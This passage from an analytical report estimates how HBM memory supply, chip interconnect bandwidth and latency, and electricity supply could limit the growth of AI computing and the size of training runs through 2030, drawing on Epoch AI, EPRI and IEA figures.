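Hardware designers have other ways to ease the memory limit. HBM4, the memory used in Rubin, doubles the number of data connections on each stack to 2,048. Wing's elevenfold gain over the A100 implies about 22 TB per second for Rubin, nearly three times the GB300's bandwidth with the same 288 GB of memory. Groq and Cerebras build chips that keep weights in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself, but SRAM takes up so much silicon that a large model has to be spread over many chips. Placing memory directly on top of the processor would shorten the connections but trap heat. SanDisk is developing high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. The company says it will hold 8 to 16 times as much as HBM at similar read speeds. Flash is slow to write and wears out,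 so it suits weights, which seldom change, better than stored context, which changes with every token.

None of these methods removes the need for HBM in the chips that dominate sales today, but with them a memory shortage reduces useful compute by less than it would if the ratio of bytes to operations were fixed.

### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. They etch memory circuits on silicon wafers, thin the wafers, run vertical wires through them, and stack eight or more layers on a base chip that handles communication with the processor. One bad layer can ruin a stack, so if each layer has a 99% chance of working, only about 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work.

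The vertical wires take up space and the stacking wastes some chips, so HBM needs more silicon per gigabyte than other DRAM. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation in current Nvidia chips, used about three times as much wafer supply per bit as standard DDR5 memory. Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore reduces the supply of other memory by about three gigabytes unless manufacturers build new plants. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers.

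Finished stacks then go to a packaging plant. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, uses a process called CoWoS to mount them next to the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring. An AI chip therefore needs processor dies, HBM and packaging, all of which are scarce.

### Which component ran short

To find out whether processor wafers, memory or packaging was limiting production, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of each went to the four largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It multiplied the number of chips each company produced, adjusted for inventory in the case of Nvidia and AMD, by the amount of each component in a chip, then divided the result by total supply. It estimated the supply of advanced processor wafers from TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates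 of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Factories make a chip's processor dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before, so Epoch AI shifted the supply period for each component to match.

The four designers used over 90% of the HBM and the packaging but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI concluded that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks. However, a high share is weak evidence of scarcity, because hardly anyone outside AI buys HBM and AI chips would take nearly all of it even in a glut. The shares do measure how much supply AI companies could still take from other buyers. Most advanced processor wafers still go into phones and PCs, and AI companies can outbid the makers of those devices, but little HBM is left to take from anyone else.

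The four designers' HBM spending grew in 2025 partly because their share of the market rose from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. By Epoch AI's figures, their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Their HBM spending therefore rose 2.7-fold, from roughly $12 billion to $32 billion, while the market as a whole grew only 1.9-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes part of the change in share to new American export controls, which cut off Chinese companies that had been buying heavily in 2024. The four designers cannot repeat that gain, so their HBM supply can now grow only about as fast as total production.

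These shares are all uncertain because companies do not publish how many chips they make or what they pay for parts. Epoch AI's HBM estimate gives about a 5% chance to an impossible result, in which the designers used more HBM than the world produced. Epoch AI considers the annual figures more reliable than the quarterly ones.

Memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Letting every cost vary to its extreme gives ranges of 42–62% and 54–73%, so the share probably rose, but by an uncertain amount. Much of the rise reflects larger memories, since the B300 carries 288 GB and the H200 carried 141 GB. The price of HBM matters less to buyers than the 63% share suggests, because they spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone, nearly twice what chip designers paid for HBM in the whole year. Nvidia could absorb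 a large rise in memory prices or pass it on, but a shortage of memory would limit the number of chips it could ship.

### The shortage of 2026

HBM prices jumped in early 2026. Epoch AI reported that by May all three manufacturers had effectively sold out and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. It expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

That forecast is plausible because memory plants take years to build. In April 2024, SK Hynix planned to finish its M15X plant, an expansion of an existing site in Cheongju, South Korea, by November 2025. It would then still have to install equipment and raise output. Micron broke ground in Boise, Idaho, in 2022 and in 2025 scheduled the first output for 2027. A company that responded to the 2026 price spike by starting a new plant could therefore expect significant production between 2028 and 2031.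 Before then, most additional HBM has to come from plants already under construction, denser chips, and wafers diverted from ordinary memory.

Packaging capacity has expanded faster. Epoch AI's sources put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage eased as TSMC added this capacity. The baseline would require capacity to keep growing at about its 2025 rate every year to 2030. If performance per unit area of silicon improves 1.35x a year, as Dean assumes, growth of 2.5x a year in new computing needs about 1.85x as much silicon each year, which is about how much TSMC's packaging capacity grew in 2025.

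Processor wafers may run short next. Epoch AI expects capacity for advanced processors to tighten as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and Dean forecast a wafer shortage after 2027. AI used 12% of the world's advanced wafer output in 2025, so its use could grow about eightfold if it displaced every other user. Under the baseline, however, the silicon going into new AI chips would grow about 22-fold by 2030, to 2.6 times the total 2025 output. If new computing grew only 2.0x a year, AI would need about 85% of that output.

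Any large expansion also needs lithography machines, which print the circuits. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that advanced processors require, and the newest DRAM uses them too. The offers to SK Hynix reportedly included paying for EUV machines. A shortage of these machines would limit the production of both processors and memory, so building more plants for one could worsen the shortage of the other. This argument is strongest for the end of the decade. In 2026 the memory makers were short of finished production lines, and AI companies could still bid for most of the world's advanced processor wafers.

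### Memory growth to 2030

Memory limits the number of new chips each year, so the estimate for the worked example starts from annual additions:

- growth in new computing = growth in HBM output × growth in computing per gigabyte of HBM

HBM output in turn depends on how many DRAM wafers the industry makes, what share of them goes to HBM, and how much HBM each wafer yields. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast in 2024 that HBM would make up more than 10% of all DRAM bits in 2025. Because HBM needs three times as much silicon per bit as other DRAM, that is about a quarter of the wafers. Switching the other three-quarters to HBM would only quadruple output, which is about 1.3x a year if spread over five years. Faster growth would require new plants and denser memory.

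Memory per unit of computing varies from chip to chip. An H100 or a B200 has about 80 GB per H100-equivalent, and an H200 has 141 GB. Rubin would have 48 GB if it is six times as fast as an H100, as Dean expected. The average for chips sold in 2025 is about 100 GB, and it falls to roughly 62, 40 and 27 GB in 2030 in the three cases below. Long contexts favor the highest figure, while compressed context and flash memory make the lower ones more practical.

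| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers in 2030 | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| DRAM wafer output, 2030 relative to 2025 | 1.6x | 2.2x | 3.0x |
| HBM per wafer, 2030 relative to 2025 | 1.75x | 2.1x | 2.6x |
| HBM output, growth per year | 1.35x | 1.65x | 1.9x |
| Computing per GB of HBM, growth per year | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| New AI computing, growth per year | 1.5x | 2.0x | 2.5x |
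| Stock at end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) | 280 million | 850 million | 2.2 billion |

The inputs are judgments, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own. The low case is close to Micron's December 2025 forecast that the HBM market would grow about 40% a year to around $100 billion in 2028. The high case matches the baseline, so memory would not slow it, but this requires HBM output to rise 25-fold. At 2025 prices, buyers would then spend about $870 billion a year on HBM alone, nearly as much as they now spend on AI chips and data centers together. The central case requires a 12-fold rise, which is still a drastic change for an industry that also has other customers to supply.

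The growth rates are five-year averages, and growth so far in 2026 has been well above the low case's average. The baseline uses the 2.5x a year that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, a rate that held despite the shortage. If additions for the whole of 2026 grow at that rate, in the low case they would grow only about 1.3x a year after that.

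## Estimating the data-transfer limit: between chips and between sites

Under the central estimate, memory supply would still allow the industry to reach 850 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. How much work those chips do also depends on how fast they can exchange results.

### Bandwidth and latency

Sending a message takes:

- transfer time = message size / bandwidth + latency

Adding links raises bandwidth, but latency depends on distance and switching. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through glass fiber. Hollow-core fiber, which carries light through air, would cut that delay by about a third.

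Adding chips to a job still makes it faster when bandwidth is short, because the new chips bring new links, although each chip does less. It doesn't help if latency determines how long the job takes.

### Why links lag behind arithmetic

A processor does arithmetic across its whole area, but its fastest links leave through its edges. Two square dies joined along one side have twice the area of a single die but only 1.5 times the perimeter. Smaller transistors increase arithmetic capacity without lengthening the edges. The metal contacts that carry signals off the chip have shrunk more slowly than transistors, and they also have to bring in power.

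Engineers can send more bits per second through each contact, but this takes energy. An H100 can exchange 900 GB per second with other chips in its server. If sending each bit takes 5 picojoules, an illustrative figure, those links use 36 of the chip's 700 watts. Links as fast as its HBM would use 134 watts.

*When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (Prasanna, 2026) estimates that computing per chip grew about 48% a year between Nvidia's A100 in 2020 and its B200 in 2025, while network capacity grew 25–32% a year. If both trends continue, by the end of 2030 a chip will do 1.8 to 2.4 times as much arithmetic for each byte it can exchange. Prasanna works for a network operator, which would benefit from more spending on links, but Nvidia's specifications support the 25% figure. The direct links on its chips went from 600 GB to 1.8 TB per second over those five years.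 The 48% includes a doubling of silicon, because the B200 has two large dies and the A100 has one. Arithmetic per die grew only about 29% a year.

Bandwidth also falls steeply with distance. Converting Prasanna's figures for an H100 gives the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to move one byte:

| Connection | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| HBM | 300 |
| NVLink, to other chips in the same server | 1,100 |
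| InfiniBand, between servers | 20,000–170,000 |
| Shared long-distance network | 6 million–60 million |

The roofline rule applies to each row. A program that sends data between servers must do at least 20,000 operations per byte sent, or the chip will spend time idle, waiting for data.

### Links inside and outside the rack

Nvidia has responded by connecting more chips with its fastest links. H100 servers join eight chips by NVLink, and the GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72. Copper cables carry the signals within the rack. Copper needs less power than optical links, but at these speeds it works only over a few meters, so longer connections are optical.

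Much less data can leave the rack than can move within it. Epoch AI's October 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* counts 72 external ports of 400 Gbit/s each, or 28.8 Tbit/s for the whole rack. Each chip can therefore send 50 GB per second out of the rack, an eighteenth of what it can send to other chips inside. Over long distances, one pair of fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, so one pair can carry more data than a rack can send. Converting the signal from light to electricity and back takes about 28 microseconds (µs) at each site.

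### What chips exchange during training

Training works through its data in batches. For each batch, the chips first run the model on it (the forward pass), then work backward through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the model's errors (the backward pass). Finally, they update the weights. In standard training, the next batch can't start until that update is finished.

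Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide this work:

| Method | What each chip or group of chips has | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients, once per batch |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | Partial sums for every token, in every layer |
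| Pipeline parallelism | A few complete layers | Each token's intermediate result, wherever one group's layers end |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the subnetworks of a sparse model | Each token's intermediate result, on its way to the right subnetwork |

In data parallelism, each copy of the model calculates a gradient from its own part of the batch, and the copies then add their gradients together. They usually do this in two rounds. Each copy first collects and adds up the values for a different slice of the gradient, then sends the total to all the others. Every copy therefore receives about two numbers per weight, however many copies there are.

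Pipeline parallelism sends little data but can leave chips idle, because the chips running the last group of layers must wait for the first results to reach them. Developers split the batch into pieces to keep every group working. With eight groups, a simple schedule leaves chips idle 47% of the time if the batch is split into eight pieces, and 10% if it is split into 64. Newer schedules can remove almost all the idle time but use more memory.

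Large training runs combine different kinds of parallelism. Tensor parallelism exchanges data most often, so developers normally keep it within a server or rack. Data parallelism suits distant sites because they then need to communicate only once per batch.

### Sending one update between sites

In 2024 Epoch AI worked out an example for a model with 16 trillion weights. At 8 bits per weight, one set of gradients is 128 terabits, and exchanging the gradients between sites takes two rounds, which doubles the data to 256 terabits. A single 51.2 Tbit/s switch needs 5 seconds to send that much. If a fiber loop of 11,000 km connects the sites, a signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around once, or 110 milliseconds for both rounds. Bandwidth therefore accounts for about 98% of the total time.

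To turn this into a limit on training, Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule, a result from DeepMind that a model should train on about 20 tokens per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so:

- training compute = 6 × weights × (20 × weights) = 120 × weights²

At 5.1 seconds per update, a 300-day run allows about 5 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, reportedly the largest batch size used for GPT-4, the model would train on 300 trillion tokens. That is about the right amount of data for a model with 16 trillion weights, and the run would use 3 × 10^28 FLOP. If the 110 milliseconds of latency were the only delay, the limit would be 6 × 10^31 FLOP, about 2,000 times higher.

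Developers can close most of that gap by buying equipment. Epoch AI thought 8 to 32 switches could serve each pair of sites, and that by 2030 each switch would be 7 to 17 times as fast. It estimated a bandwidth of 4 to 20 petabits per second (Pbit/s) between sites, enough for training runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

### The latency wall

Latency also limits training within one building. The layers of a model have to run in order, and so do the batches, so a training run must satisfy:

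- least time per layer × number of layers × number of batches ≤ length of the run

Even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 µs on an A100, and combining results across an eight-chip server takes another 9.2 µs, for a total of 13.7 µs. Epoch AI counts four successive multiplications per layer in each direction, so the eight multiplications take about 110 µs per layer for each batch.

Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 µs and found that a model trained in nine months could have at most 700 trillion weights. By the Chinchilla rule, that model would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens. Nine months is 24 million seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds per batch, enough for about 850 layers. The run would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

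A run that large would also have to split each layer across several servers. Epoch AI considered a cluster of 300 million H100s in which each exchange involves 16 servers. The delay rises to 50 µs per multiplication and 400 µs per layer, and the largest possible run falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI put the latency wall at 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP.

Larger batches push the wall back because they reduce the number of steps. If the number of layers stays fixed, doubling the batch size allows twice as many weights and twice as many tokens, so training compute can quadruple. But larger batches eventually stop helping. A gradient calculated from one batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and a larger batch only makes the estimate more precise. In a common approximation:

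- progress per batch = greatest possible progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

A training step with a batch of the critical size makes half the greatest possible progress. Doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so the developer uses twice as much computing for a third more progress. For its range, Epoch AI assumes that the usable batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the number of weights, an assumption it calls speculative.

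### When links begin to slow training

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that links begin to slow training at a much smaller scale, about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for H100s. Beyond that, chips in their simulation fall below 80% of the speed one chip could sustain alone. At recent growth rates, the largest runs would reach this size in late 2027.

To finish a larger run in the same time, a developer has to use more chips, and each chip gets a smaller block of every multiplication. If a chip's block is a cube, halving its sides reduces the arithmetic to an eighth but the data exchanged only to a quarter. The chip then has to move twice as many bytes per operation, and if the blocks keep shrinking, the links eventually can't carry the data fast enough.

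This threshold is lower than Epoch AI's wall mainly because it marks the start of a slowdown, and developers could still train larger models at lower efficiency. For the absolute limit set by latency, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, well within Epoch AI's range. They assume a three-month run and batches of 4 million tokens, which lower the limit, but also only 100 layers and 36 µs per layer, which raise it, so the differences nearly cancel out. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Epoch AI took its 4.5 µs figure from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's experiments.

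Better links would raise the threshold. It would rise to 1 × 10^29 FLOP if all latencies were cut tenfold, to 4 × 10^29 if every chip were connected at NVLink speed, and to 5 × 10^31 with both changes. Racks of 72 chips are a step in this direction, as the simulated H100 servers held only eight.

The result depends even more on batch size, because the threshold in the simplified formula grows with the square of the batch size. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens, and using that figure raises the threshold about 250-fold, to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The 2 × 10^28 figure is therefore better treated as a pessimistic case than as a central estimate.

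### A training run across 23 sites

A developer that can't get enough electricity in one place could spread a training run over several sites. In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI designed a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States (the subtitle says a dozen), connected by a 4,800 km fiber loop. The run would use about 51,000 NVL72 racks for 100 days to train a sparse model with 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. It would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as training Grok 4.

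Epoch AI extrapolated published experiments to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. Training the model on 2,000 trillion tokens therefore takes 1.8 million updates, with 4.8 seconds for each. The gradients, at 16 bits per weight, total about 1.1 petabits. A 6 Pbit/s link sends them in 190 milliseconds, and travel time around the loop adds 24 milliseconds. The exchange takes about 220 milliseconds in all, which would lengthen training by at most 5%. The delay could be shorter, since sites can start sending some gradients while they calculate the rest.

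Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the racks. It still expects companies to prefer large single sites, because a network has more points of failure and requires permits in many places.

The design also assumes that the links lose almost no packets. Some common data-center protocols respond to one lost packet by resending everything after it, which is a lot of data on a long, fast link. In Prasanna's rough model of a 400 Gbit/s link with a 56-millisecond round trip, losing one packet in 100,000 cuts useful throughput to 24%. Dedicated fiber and better protocols can avoid this, but an ordinary shared network would not be good enough.

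Companies have already spread training across sites on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-weight model on two data centers 1,000 km apart. The online reference page *multicluster training* reports that Nvidia has proposed adding support for several data centers to the library its chips use to communicate. Nvidia calls networking between data centers "scale-across" networking.

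### Training with less communication

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training that one organization coordinates across distant sites from training on volunteers' computers without a central coordinator. Volunteers have much slower links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 by ordinary data parallelism over 60 Mbit/s home connections would take 5,000 years.

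A method called DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites by letting each site train on its own for many batches before they combine their changes. Its developers trained for up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the changes in parts while training continues and shortens each number to 4 bits. It needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

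The efficiency loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites results in which training across eight sites instead of one had the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computing as one site for the same result. For a developer with a 10 GW cluster, that extra computing would cost much more than a few hundred million dollars of fiber. Google's interest in these methods may have more to do with handling equipment failures and reusing old hardware. Its researchers continue the work in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

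As of December 2025, the largest runs by volunteer projects used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest commercial runs. The volunteer runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doubts the projects can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

Reinforcement learning needs less synchronization. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which separate machines can do with weights that are a few updates old. These machines send back text, which takes far less data than gradients. Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained its 32-billion-weight INTELLECT-2 this way on more than 800 machines. Shortly after the launch, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported 18 contributors across America, Australia and northern Europe. The machines generating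 attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the weights. As developers use more of their computing for reinforcement learning, links between sites will matter less.

Running trained models rarely requires fast links between sites, since each site can serve its own users. If a conversation has to move, the new site can either receive its stored context or recompute it. Prasanna calculates that for a typical 70-billion-weight model, sending the context is faster than recomputing it when the link runs above roughly 9 to 14 Gbit/s. With a slower link, the new site can still take over the conversation by recomputing the context, which takes some extra arithmetic.

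### Data transfer to 2030

Slow links could limit the largest single training run, though not the world's total stock of chips. They already limit the speed of one model. At 13.7 µs per multiplication and four multiplications per layer, a model with 100 layers takes 5.5 milliseconds per token, or about 180 tokens a second for one user. More chips would not make it faster, though the existing ones can serve other users while idle.

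The worked example depends on how much work a given stock of chips can do. The table assumes that links limit the speed of some jobs in the low and central cases, and that the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth widens by 19% a year in the low case and 12% in the central case. The shares of computing affected are estimates based on judgment.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing slowed by links | 40% | 20% | 0% |
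| Fraction of peak speed in those jobs, 2030 relative to 2025 | 0.42 | 0.57 | – |
| Useful compute per H100-equivalent, 2030 relative to 2025 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| Useful compute of the 2.0 billion baseline stock, in 2025 H100-equivalents | 1.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Largest single training run | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |

The low figure for the largest run comes from Epoch AI's 23-site design, which uses existing equipment. The central and high figures are the middle and top of Epoch AI's range for links between sites in 2030. A developer that used a tenth of the baseline stock for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, so links between sites would prevent that run only in the low case.

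The data-transfer limit reduces useful compute much less than the memory limit does. Even in the low case, the reduction is equivalent to the baseline growing 2.4x a year instead of 2.5x.

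## Estimating the electricity limit

Links between chips reduce the baseline's computing only slightly. Limits on electricity supply could reduce it much more, because the baseline needs about 550 GW of power capacity at the end of 2030, and AI had about 30 GW at the end of 2025. To judge whether suppliers can add that much capacity, a forecaster has to convert computing into watts and then count the power plants, grid connections and generators that could be ready in time.

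### From computing to watts

For a single training run, the conversion is:

- power = training compute / (length of the run × utilization × peak speed per watt)

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. An H100 is rated at 700 W, and its share of the servers, network, cooling and power distribution brings the total to 1,700 W per chip, so the run needed 27 MW. The formula also gives 27 MW if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, because the run averaged 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s (4 × 10^25 FLOP over 72 days) and each watt supplied 5.9 × 10^11 FLOP/s at peak.

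Epoch AI expected the largest training run of 2030 to be 5,000 times bigger, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP. With the same chips and the same 72 days, it would need 136 GW. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this. Chips had been getting 1.28x more efficient each year, which would make them about 4x more efficient by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve the remaining power. Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, which would make them 3 times as long by 2030 and spread the same work over more days. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

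Changing one factor at a time shows how much the result depends on each:

| Factor | Epoch AI's value | Value that lowers power | Value that raises power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute, 2024–2030 | 5,000x | 3x a year: 0.8 GW | 5x a year: 18 GW |
| Chip efficiency | 4x | 1.4x a year: 3.0 GW | 1.2x a year: 7.6 GW |
| Number format | 8-bit | 4-bit: 2.8 GW | 16-bit: 11 GW |
| Length of the run | 216 days | 300 days: 4.1 GW | 100 days: 12 GW |

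The growth rate of training compute affects the estimate most. Whether compute triples or quintuples each year changes the result about twentyfold, while none of the other ranges changes it more than fourfold. Run length also has little room to grow. Epoch AI thought runs longer than a year were unlikely because developers would rather start again with better methods.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, published a newer estimate with Epoch AI in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). The report puts the largest training runs of mid-2025 at 100–150 MW, compared with 22 MW for GPT-4 in early 2023, and projects 1–2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. EPRI assumes that training compute grows 4.2x a year, efficiency 33–52% (including gains from shorter number formats) and run length 10–20%. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency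 and run length gives power growth of 2.3x to 2.9x a year. At that rate, 150 MW in mid-2025 would become 6 to 17 GW at the start of 2030.

Power use grew slightly more slowly in the past, at 2.2x a year, because runs also became 25–50% longer each year. EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly now that runs last more than 100 days, so more of the growth in computing will require more power.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. Epoch AI's figure of 6 GW falls within that range, as does the 9 GW reported for the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Most of these figures rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

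A run of this size would strain any single site. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, and in 2024 Epoch AI thought campuses of 2 to 5 GW would be feasible by 2030. A developer can spread the run over several sites, so the world's total electricity supply is the more important limit.

If computing per watt improves by 40% a year, the power needed for each H100-equivalent falls from 1.5 kW at the end of 2025 to 0.28 kW at the end of 2030. One gigawatt then runs 3.6 million H100-equivalents, up from about 670,000.

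### Gigawatts that do not compare

Published power figures often differ by a factor of two or more because they measure different things.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that processors use only about 40% of the power in an AI data center. A forecaster who takes the chips' 12 GW for the world total would understate the need for power plants by a factor of 2.5. IT power is a broader measure that covers servers and network equipment but excludes cooling and losses in power distribution. Epoch AI multiplies it by 1.2 to estimate the power used by a whole AI data center, and by up to 1.5 for other data centers.

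Data centers also draw less power on average than their rated capacity. Experts told Epoch AI that the average is 40–50% of capacity, and the Virginia utility Dominion gave 60% for the data centers it serves. The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, an average of 55 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. If AI data centers drew half of their 30 GW capacity on average, they used about 15 GW, or roughly a quarter of the total. Comparing the full 30 GW with the 55 GW average would wrongly put AI's share at more than half.

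Announced capacity can be many times the capacity in operation. In April 2026, Epoch AI found 0.3 GW operating at Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project, and expected the project to exceed 9 GW by 2029. The Information reports that many multi-gigawatt sites won't reach full power for years. Even a finished site may draw little power at first, because operators install servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they initially need.

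Forecasts for all data centers are a poor guide to AI capacity, because a modest error in total growth produces a large error in the amount left for AI. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated US capacity for AI in 2030 by subtracting other uses from the total. It assumed that total capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, and that other uses would grow to 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the total grew 10% a year instead, only 11 GW would be left for AI, and if it grew 20%, about 60 GW would be left.

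### How fast AI's power is growing

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. Computing capacity at the largest site grew 3.3x a year over nearly the same period, so computing per watt must have improved by about 1.4x a year, which matches the usual trend. Sites that will set the next records are already under construction. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the first phase of a new Meta site should have 1.7 GW by early 2028, about the peak demand of Seattle.

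The world total has probably grown nearly as fast. If the stock of computing grows 2.6-fold during 2026 and efficiency 1.4-fold, AI will need about 56 GW by the end of the year. This estimate is based on chip sales, not metered electricity use. Satellite tracking by the International Energy Agency (IEA) supports this rate of growth. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of its 2026 report, finds that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, or more than doubled each year.

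According to the same summary, electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew only 50% in 2025. Part of the difference may be because new sites were still filling up, or because the IEA's category includes older sites that grew slowly. Many of the chips Epoch AI counts may also not have been running yet.

Estimates of the current level disagree even more. In August 2025 EPRI put US capacity for AI at 5 GW. A few months later Epoch AI put capacity for the whole world at 30 GW. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because the United States very likely had more than a sixth of the total. EPRI expects more than 50 GW in the US by 2030, which is growth of about 1.6x a year. Applying that growth rate to Epoch AI's 30 GW would give 300 GW worldwide, so a forecast depends heavily on whether it uses EPRI's growth rate or its 2030 figure.

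### The IEA's four cases

In 2025 the IEA published four cases for the electricity use of all data centers, starting from 415 TWh in 2024.

- The Base Case continues growth and efficiency gains like those of the previous five years. Use reaches 945 TWh in 2030.
- In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster. Use triples by 2030, to about 1,250 TWh, and reaches about 1,700 TWh in 2035.
- The High Efficiency Case has lower energy needs because chips and models improve faster.
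- In the Headwinds Case, adoption slows or a lack of infrastructure delays construction. Use is only about 700 TWh in 2035, less than the Base Case has in 2030.

The 2026 edition barely changes the central projection, which is now 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. In this projection, AI-focused data centers triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of the 2025 edition, the only significant revision was a lower Lift-Off Case for the next few years because of physical limits on construction. The IEA thinks new factories for chips and energy equipment could raise electricity use after 2030 above what it previously expected.

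The IEA's central projection is an average of 108 GW for all kinds of data centers combined. If AI capacity also triples from 30 GW, it reaches 90 GW at the end of 2030. That looks low, because AI capacity would be 56 GW at the end of 2026 and could then grow only 13% a year, an abrupt slowdown from roughly doubling. The IEA expects shortages to slow growth, but those include shortages of memory and packaging, so its projection is not an estimate of how much electricity AI could get.

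Another set of scenarios varies how long rapid growth lasts. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assumes that the acceleration after ChatGPT continues for two, five, or at least eight years. Its model checks each scenario against the supply of money, chips and power in the US. Varying the duration is useful because a power supply that is sufficient for two more years of doubling may be far too small for five.

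### Waits for equipment and connections

The United States could generate much more electricity than it uses. Its power plants have a capacity of about 1,200 GW but produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. However, utilities need spare plants for the hottest and coldest hours, and a data center needs a connection that can deliver the power. The magazine Works in Progress argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centers and that the problem is getting it to them.

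CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, and claims that the big cloud companies can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already have. Utilities sometimes postpone power they have promised. In a typical case, according to SemiAnalysis, a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027, then says it can't deliver until 2029 because large transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive sooner. Kauf's presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks.

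Lead times vary from months to a decade. A data center takes two or three years to build, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but the power system usually takes longer. The think tank IFP describes ten-year delays for transmission lines and for connecting new power plants to the grid.

| Source of supply | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines on site, small scale | 4 months for xAI's 140 MW site | Ostrovsky |
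| Large new supply from gas or solar | 3–5 years | Epoch AI |
| Power station of more than 3 GW | about 5 years | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS |
| New transmission line | about 10 years | IFP |

A project with a five-year lead time had to start by the end of 2025 to supply power by the end of 2030. Decisions made from late 2026 onward can still lead to on-site generation, some new gas and solar plants, and better use of existing connections, but they come too late for most new transmission lines.

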